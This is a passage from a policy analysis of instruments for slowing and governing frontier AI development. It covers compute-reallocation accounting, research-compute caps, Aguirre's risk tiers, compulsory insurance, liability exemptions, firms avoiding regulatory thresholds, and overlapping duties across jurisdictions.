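California's report leaves open how a limit on AI research would work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on 17 November, proposes slowing progress by moving a company's compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers. Much of the proposal concerns the accounts that would show whether a company had done so.

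Each company would first log everything its chips do, measured in chip-hours. For a research job, the log would record its owner, the chip type, the time, the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that it started in turn. When a model answered a customer, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text and whether the company later used that text for training. It would also include the conversation unless the customer's contract forbade storing it.

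The company would convert all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and classify each job using both AI and human review. Capabilities research includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities research. The company would also estimate how much of its compute stood idle, for instance because chips were broken or newly installed.

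It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of its method and an estimate of the error. A third-party auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety framework that California already requires, so that a false figure could bring a penalty, and later move them to a channel with heavier liability, such as financial reports.

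Their illustrative company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% to serve customers whose conversations it then trains on, for a total of 66%. Serving other customers takes 19%, and the rest goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips. After reallocation, capabilities research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The company could earn much more from its existing models while slowing the development of new ones.

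Lowering the share from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. But if the company's total compute grew at the 4.1-fold yearly rate that Kumar and Manning assume for AI as a whole, 20% of it would equal the original amount after about ten months. A fixed share therefore delays research by less than a year and then lets it grow at the old rate, unless the regulator keeps lowering the share. AI Futures Project also criticizes fixed shares, arguing that most of the time they gain comes while models are fairly weak, and that extra time would be most valuable later, when models are more dangerous and could help more with safety research.

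Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 projects not labelled as capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If a company had wrongly labelled a tenth of this compute, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be about 45%, though it would rise quickly over several disclosures. These odds hold only if the descriptions are honest and readers can tell what a project is for.

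Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more. The auditor could still easily distinguish it from a company using 66%.

### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also proposes moving resources out of risky research, but only after automated research crosses a threshold. Its plan responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI development. Under the plan, which Fist, Khan and colleagues describe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the government would first specify when automated research was likely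 to pose severe risks. It would then give companies that passed that point incentives to move compute and staff into safety research, protection against misuse, or wider use of existing AI.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would set the thresholds in guidelines. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs, how to monitor AI agents, and how to redirect resources without ruining the companies. If a threshold were crossed, the government would only consider redirecting resources, and the institute doesn't think today's level of automation justifies doing it.

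The institute finds the evidence on acceleration mixed. Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest that its Mythos models set a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Acting now could give up useful progress to prevent an acceleration that may never come. The institute would accept much faster progress than today's if the risks stayed manageable.

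Waiting for a threshold works only if there is time to act after it is crossed. In the institute's most worrying scenario, jumps in ability as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos happen every week or every day. A government that began considering its options only then would probably be too late. Dean and Larsen's approach avoids this delay if companies start reallocating early, but the companies then bear the burden whether or not the danger is real.

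The two plans could fit together, since a threshold for automated research needs the kind of accounts that Dean and Larsen describe, but they differ on whether companies should have to publish these accounts. The institute wants companies to share how they divide their compute, but would legally require them to share only information about risk management. Because publishing compute information would be voluntary, a company that expected to cross a threshold would have a strong reason to stop. The institute would partly make up for this by placing CAISI staff inside the companies, where they could see some of the same information.

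### Sorting research by purpose

Both plans assume that somebody can tell risky research from the rest. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capabilities research. They think this matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from the compute left outside that category. This standard is reasonable, but it also limits research that improves both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful, so the work would count towards the 20%. A company short of research compute might then drop the safety projects that brought in the least money.

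AI Futures Project is more doubtful. It expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects are probably a mixture. It would therefore require companies to use a minimum share of compute for safety research and to publish the results and nearly all of the code. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, researchers might avoid using the company's best methods in their safety experiments for fear of leaking them, which would make the results less relevant to its strongest models. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it to perhaps 25% if the arrangement worked.

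The group's own projections show how much it could matter if research is mislabeled. In one example, companies must use 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for capabilities research. The group assumes that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective amount of capabilities research is double what the accounts show.

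Work for outside customers is the easiest category to verify, because each customer has an account and pays a bill. A minimum share of compute for customers is therefore easier to enforce than a maximum for capabilities research. But a company could ask a customer to generate training data with the company's model and then buy the data back. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' conversations.

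The Institute for Progress plan needs an even finer distinction, because its thresholds concern research that AI systems carry out. If a person chooses an experiment, an AI agent writes the code and another agent analyses the results, it is unclear how much of the compute counts as automated research. California would face the same question when developers disclosed the compute they use to automate AI development.

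Sorting compute by purpose seems accurate enough for large changes. A company might mislabel a few per cent of its compute without detection, but hardly the 46% that Dean and Larsen move out of capabilities research in their example. Sorting is much less suitable for a legal limit where a difference of 2% would decide whether a company had broken the law.

### What a ceiling on one training run misses

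A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If it uses 66% of them for capabilities research, that research gets about 8 × 10^26 operations. The company could put all of these into a single training run without reaching Aguirre's proposed ceiling of 10^27. It could instead run 800 experiments of 10^24 operations each in search of better algorithms, or have thousands of AI agents write and test research code. If the share for capabilities research were 20%, all such work would have to fit within 2.5 × 10^26 operations.

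*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore proposes a hard cap on a company's total research compute, with a progressive tax below it. A ceiling on single runs would be only a backstop. Unlike a cap set as a fixed share of the company's compute, a cap set as a number of operations would not rise as the company bought more chips.

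The table shows which kinds of progress each limit would affect.

| Source of greater capability | Ceiling on one run | Capability cap | Limit on research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run above the ceiling | Yes | If tests find the ability | Only if the company exceeds its total |
| Many small experiments on algorithms | No | No | Yes |
| AI agents doing research | No | No | Yes |
| Further training of an existing model | Depends on the counting rule | If somebody tests it again | Yes |
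| Tools that a customer adds | No | If somebody tests it again | No |
| A small company's dangerous biological model | No | If tests find the ability | Probably not |

A limit on research compute would miss small developers, because it only works for companies large enough to keep detailed records and pay an auditor. It also would not prevent discoveries that people make with little computing. And because a company can divide its allowance as it likes, the company in the example could save up its 2.5 × 10^26 operations for a single run half the size of Grok 4's, unless there were also a ceiling on single runs.

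## Combining the instruments into one graduated regime

A ceiling on single training runs, a capability cap and a limit on research compute each leave open some route to a dangerous model, so a legislature would probably need several instruments. It would then have to decide how much evidence of danger should trigger each one.

### Matching the duty to the evidence

In the invented figures used earlier, notification was worthwhile if at least one model in 1,000 was dangerous, testing if at least one in 250 was, and insurance if at least one in 20 was. Suppose one in 200 models above a compute threshold is dangerous. Crossing the threshold is then enough to justify notification and testing, but not insurance.

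Now suppose the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. About one in 12 of the flagged models is dangerous, so insuring them is worthwhile. Among the models that pass, only about one in 1,900 is dangerous. The test costs $2 million and lets most developers avoid a $50 million premium.

Regulators should also consider how easily they can undo a mistake. A developer that had to test a harmless model has lost some time and money, and one that had to insure it can drop the policy once better tests show the model is harmless. But a developer that deleted its weights can't get them back without repeating the run. Duties that are expensive or hard to undo should therefore require evidence beyond compute. Planned compute can trigger notification, testing and protection against theft, while safeguards, insurance and limits on release should depend on the test results.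 Heim and Koessler consider the European AI Act mostly consistent with this approach, partly because a developer above the threshold can still argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

Before a new model is trained, the developer usually has an older one that can be tested. If that model reached a capability threshold for cyberattacks, a larger successor probably will too. A law could require a permit for that developer's next training run and only notification for equally large runs by other developers.

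A precautionary compute cap departs from this approach because it imposes the heaviest duty based on compute alone. Its advocates reply that better evidence may arrive too late and that the harm could be permanent, whereas governments can allow a postponed run later. If a forbidden model would be worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the cap is worthwhile when the model's chance of causing the catastrophe is above one in 10,000.

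*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a related case for risk limits in general. It recommends setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now rather than waiting for better data, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. It doesn't propose a compute cap. A margin of safety for a cap would have to start from an estimate of where the danger begins, and nobody has a reliable one. Nor can anyone tell a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe, which would just justify the ban in the example, from a one-in-a-million chance, which would not. The defence is therefore most persuasive for a cap well above existing models, where the ban would do the least harm if the fear is mistaken.

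### Aguirre's five tiers

Anthony Aguirre's appendices to Keep the Future Human contain a complete graduated design. Except at the top, its tiers depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence instead of compute. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or consequential actions without much human oversight. It is strong in generality if it can do many things it was not specifically trained for, and in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

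| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three traits | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus required features such as a permanent kill switch |
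| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In RT-2 it must show that the risk of major harm is below a level the authorities have set. In RT-3 the system must also be controllable, secure against cyberattack, aligned with human values and hard to misuse. The prohibition in RT-4 lasts until an international agreement lifts it.

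Aguirre places GPT-4 in RT-1 because it is general but neither autonomous nor expert. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is also in RT-1 because it is expert but narrow. Another of Aguirre's examples, an AI agent that matches experts across many fields and works for hours without supervision, would be in RT-3, so its developer would need approval before training it.

Strict liability starts at about RT-3. It is joint and several, meaning that a victim can claim the full amount from any responsible party. Ordinary fault-based liability applies if a system is weak, narrow or passive, which broadly corresponds to the lower tiers. It also applies if the developer has proved the system safe or shown that the expected harm is negligible. Most of these exemptions require an agency or an accredited auditor to approve a safety case.

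The strict liability exemption for models at least ten times below the caps, which means at most 10^26 operations in training, fits badly with the tiers. An autonomous expert model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations could need government approval as an RT-3 system and still be exempt. A small model dangerous enough for RT-3 would also be exempt.

Aguirre leaves several other questions open. He gives examples of strong and weak traits but no tests for them. A developer also has to know its model's tier before training, when it can only forecast the traits. He sets no number for the authorised level of risk and no penalties for breaking the rules. Without a duty to insure, strict liability would be worth little to a bankrupt developer's victims. A narrow model that designs pathogens would be in RT-1, with no duties before training. The top tier is ambiguous because it covers any model that "also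 exceeds" the compute limits, which could mean every model above the limits or only those that also have all three traits.

### One regime and four developers

Suppose a university trains a model with 10^24 operations, and a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains one with 3 × 10^25. Two large companies, each earning more than $500 million a year, train models with 8 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations. The model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations can break into well-defended networks. The other three turn out to have no dangerous abilities.

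Under the first three rules in the table, every covered developer must test its model and buy $500 million of insurance. Under the fourth, every developer above 10^25 FLOP must test, but only those whose models reach a capability threshold need safeguards and insurance. Testing costs $2 million. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover to cost about 6 to 10% of the policy limit, and expects that probably no insurer would sell much more than $500 million. At 10%, $500 million of cover costs $50 million.

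| Developer | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 and $500 million revenue | Tests above 10^25, other duties by result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University, 10^24 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Start-up, 3 × 10^25 | Tests, insurance | Nothing | Nothing | Tests |
| Large company, 8 × 10^25, strong cyber capability | Tests, insurance | Nothing | Tests, insurance | Tests, safeguards, insurance |
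| Large company, 3 × 10^26 | Tests, insurance | Tests, insurance | Tests, insurance | Tests |
| Total cost of tests and insurance | $156 million | $52 million | $104 million | $56 million |

The compute-only threshold of 10^25 covers the only dangerous model, but it costs the start-up more than its annual revenue for a harmless one. The threshold of 10^26 misses the dangerous model and costs the developer of a harmless one $52 million. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10^26, with periodic reviews, but does not settle what other trigger should then cover a model like the dangerous one here.

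The revenue condition works here only because the dangerous model belongs to a rich company. If the start-up had the cyber model, it would owe nothing, although it is the developer least able to pay for the damage. A revenue condition makes sense for paperwork that small companies can't afford, but for insurance it exempts the companies most likely to be judgment-proof.

Under the rule with evaluations, the start-up would have to insure the cyber model, and the premium would equal the company's whole revenue. It would have to raise more money, sell the model to a larger company or keep it off the market. That is harsh, but the premium would reflect a risk that victims would otherwise bear. The university would still owe nothing if its model designed viruses, so the regime would also need a trigger for biological training data, like the one in Executive Order 14110.

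Insurance that starts only after a bad test result may start too late, since the attack on Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation. The cyber company should therefore have cover before it tests a new model if its previous one was close to the capability threshold. A developer with no previous model could start with the modest cover suggested earlier.

Trout would also require the company at 3 × 10^26 to buy insurance if it is at the frontier, regardless of its test results. Tests can miss dangers, which is a fair reason for caution. But with the error rates above, insuring a model that passed would be worth the $50 million premium only if at least a third of all similar models, including those that fail the tests, were dangerous. That fraction would be lower if the insurance were cheaper or the disaster it might prevent were larger.

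### Stopping just below a threshold

Under the rule that imposes every duty at 10^26 operations, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 could avoid $52 million in duties by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25. It would use a tenth less compute, probably lose very little capability, and save about $8 million in chip rental at Heim and Koessler's price. It can choose this total before the run begins, which is easier than shrinking an existing business.

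French labour law is a well-studied example. Firms with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found many firms with 49 employees and far fewer with 50. They estimated that the rules cost affected firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would, and cost the economy 3.4% of GDP when wages adjust slowly. The think tank ITIF (2021) summarised another study, covering more than 150,000 French firms, which found that the threshold discouraged innovation among firms just below it.

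But much of the apparent effect may come from false reporting. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the headcounts employers declared on tax forms with social security records of individual workers. The peak at 49 employees disappeared in the social security data. Many firms had grown past the threshold and declared a smaller workforce, because the legal headcount was hard for outsiders to check and false declarations brought no real penalty. The economic cost may therefore be much lower than Garicano and colleagues estimated, since they assumed that firms comply.

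The finding is a warning for compute thresholds, because the developer may be the only one who knows how much compute it used. If a regulator saw many declared totals just below 10^26, it couldn't tell from those figures whether developers were training smaller models or lying. It would need independent evidence, such as cloud providers' records.

The evidence of real avoidance is clearer for American banks. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and still more on those above $50 billion. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, found unusually many banks just below both thresholds. They found no such clusters before the law, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no rule changed. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, also found that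 banks just below a threshold expanded their assets and lending more slowly.

Alvero and colleagues used the size of these clusters to estimate that the rules cost banks 0.41% of profits at $10 billion and another 0.11% at $50 billion, or about $4 million a year in total for a bank with $50 billion in assets. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. Even small costs can thus change behaviour, and regulators should be careful about accepting an industry's own figures for the burden of a rule.

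Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI developers, and there may be too few large models to show a cluster. Companies have many ordinary reasons to train smaller models, so the disclosure that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations doesn't show avoidance.

### Smaller steps and anti-avoidance rules

The most direct remedy is to make each step smaller. In 2019 American regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold for large banks with steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), banks then clustered less just below $50 billion and grew past that point at roughly twice the previous rate. New clusters appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. The $100 billion step added entirely new duties, while the $250 billion step mostly tightened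 existing ones.

This is limited evidence for small steps, because regulators removed the $50 billion threshold, so banks no longer had a reason to stay below it. The study suggests that thresholds with cheaper duties distort behaviour less, but it doesn't show that several small steps cause less avoidance in total than one large step. Too many steps also make the law hard to follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes separate American bank rules that change at $500 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $5 billion in assets.

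In the invented regime, only the $2 million test starts at 10^25, so a developer saves much less by stopping just below that threshold than it would if insurance started there too. Insurance starts at the capability threshold instead, so a developer saves money by scoring just below it. A law can reduce that incentive by making the required cover rise gradually with the test score. If $500 million of cover became compulsory at a score of 60%, a model scoring 59% would need none. If cover instead rose by $25 million for each percentage point above 50%, a model scoring 59% would need $225 million and one scoring 60% would need $250 million.

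The regime can also give developers time to comply. For most of the period Askenazy and colleagues studied, the main French duties applied only after a firm had been above the threshold for 12 months within three years, and the firm then had another year to comply. A similar delay would suit audits and published frameworks, especially for a growing start-up, but not safety tests or insurance, because a dangerous model can cause harm on its first day.

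Some companies avoid a threshold by dividing their business. American law limits debit-card fees for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *TLDR Financial Threshholds* (2026), a brief critical of such thresholds, financial technology firms keep the higher fees by working with banks below that size. An AI law could count affiliates together and add up the compute that several companies put into one model. It could also require a short declaration for any run above, say, half the threshold, so that officials could review runs that stopped just short of it.

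Developers can also avoid a threshold by changing how they train. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, propose adjusting the compute count for the compute saved. For a model built by reusing an earlier one, for example through distillation, they would assume a saving of up to tenfold. For model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it, they would assume a saving of 20–76%.

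The tenfold adjustment would raise the cyber model's count from 8 × 10^25 operations to 8 × 10^26 if its developer had distilled it. If the developer had used model expansion, the adjusted count would be between 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26. Either adjustment would bring the model to or above the 10^26 threshold. But the start-up's harmless model would also count as 3 × 10^26 if it was distilled, even if distillation had saved only half the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure these savings. The adjustments are therefore reasonable for deciding which models to test but too rough for imposing insurance or a ban.

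They also recommend taking inference compute into account, because using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount can often replace about 99% of training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that neither the AI Act's threshold nor the one in the revoked executive order addresses inference, and that exemptions for internal use make the problem worse. The regime in the example would need to require developers to retest a model when they greatly increase the compute available to it, even without further training.

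### Whether insurance can replace standards

Some companies would rather satisfy an insurer than a regulator, and insurers do sometimes raise standards. Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication normal in the 2010s. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, use the wider record of cyber insurance to argue against relying on insurance for AI safety. The two accounts are compatible because insurers can easily require inexpensive precautions that they know to work, and frontier AI has few of those. CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal" for now, meaning that they are pulling back from covering AI.

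Even a careful insurer has no financial reason to reduce damage above its policy limit, so standards have to address that damage. Competition further weakens an insurer's incentive to reduce risk, because a customer made safer by its research can switch to a cheaper rival. Trout's proposed industry mutual would reduce this problem, at least under strict liability.

Liability and insurance also do little to pay for research that makes everyone's models safer. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls this a public-good problem, because competitors benefit from such research without paying for it. Trout thinks a mutual insurer could fund some of it on its members' behalf. Otherwise the government would have to pay or require developers to contribute.

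Insurance is useful alongside standards because an insurer can charge more to a developer that meets the minimum but remains unusually risky. The worst combination would be a compensation fund with flat contributions and no strict rules. Trout's example of flat contributions is the American oil spill fund, which collects a fixed tax on each barrel however careful the company is. He considers this reasonable only with stringent regulation.

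### Whether compliance should limit liability

A developer that passes every required test may ask for protection from lawsuits in return. Such protection would reward compliance and make premiums more predictable. But complete protection would defeat the purpose of compulsory insurance, because the insurer pays only when the developer is liable. Suppose the cyber company follows every rule and its model still causes $300 million of damage. If compliance is a full defence, the victims get nothing, even though the company paid $50 million for insurance.

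Full protection from liability also removes the financial reason to do more than the rules require, which is especially risky while nobody knows which safeguards work. Aguirre's version is more demanding. Most of his exemptions require an approved argument that the system is weak, limited or safe, and exempt developers are still liable when they are at fault. A legislature could instead protect compliant developers only from punitive damages and leave them liable for the harm, so the insurance would still pay victims.

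In the abstract on LexBlog, Geistfeld notes that liability insurance often pays for injuries that victims' own health insurance already covers, and that the public pays for both through higher prices. Limiting strict liability and compulsory cover to catastrophes, rather than extending them to every small accident, would avoid most of this duplication.

### Duties in several jurisdictions

A company with a model trained using 3 × 10^26 operations must already deal with the European Union and California, and from January 2027 it must also deal with New York and Illinois. Overlapping disclosure duties add fairly little work. The company can meet the shortest deadline for reporting an incident and send much the same facts to each authority. It can also reuse one set of tests if regulators accept the same methods, though a regulator that accepts another's tests depends on how well those tests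 were done.

Insurance requirements are much harder to combine across states. If three states each required a separate $500 million policy, the company would need $1.5 billion of cover, which is probably more than it could buy. If all three accepted the same policy, one disaster could use it up, and the states would need a rule for dividing the money among victims. Requiring several permits compounds regulators' mistakes. If three regulators each independently refused one harmless model in ten, 27% of harmless models would be denied at least one permit.

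When thresholds differ, the lowest one matters most to a developer that sells everywhere. The start-up at 3 × 10^25 FLOP is below the American state thresholds but above the European one. If Europe required only tests, the start-up would probably do them, but it might choose not to sell there if it had to pay a $50 million premium. A training cap in one country could have even less effect on the model, because the developer may just train it abroad. A rule on sales would still apply to that model.
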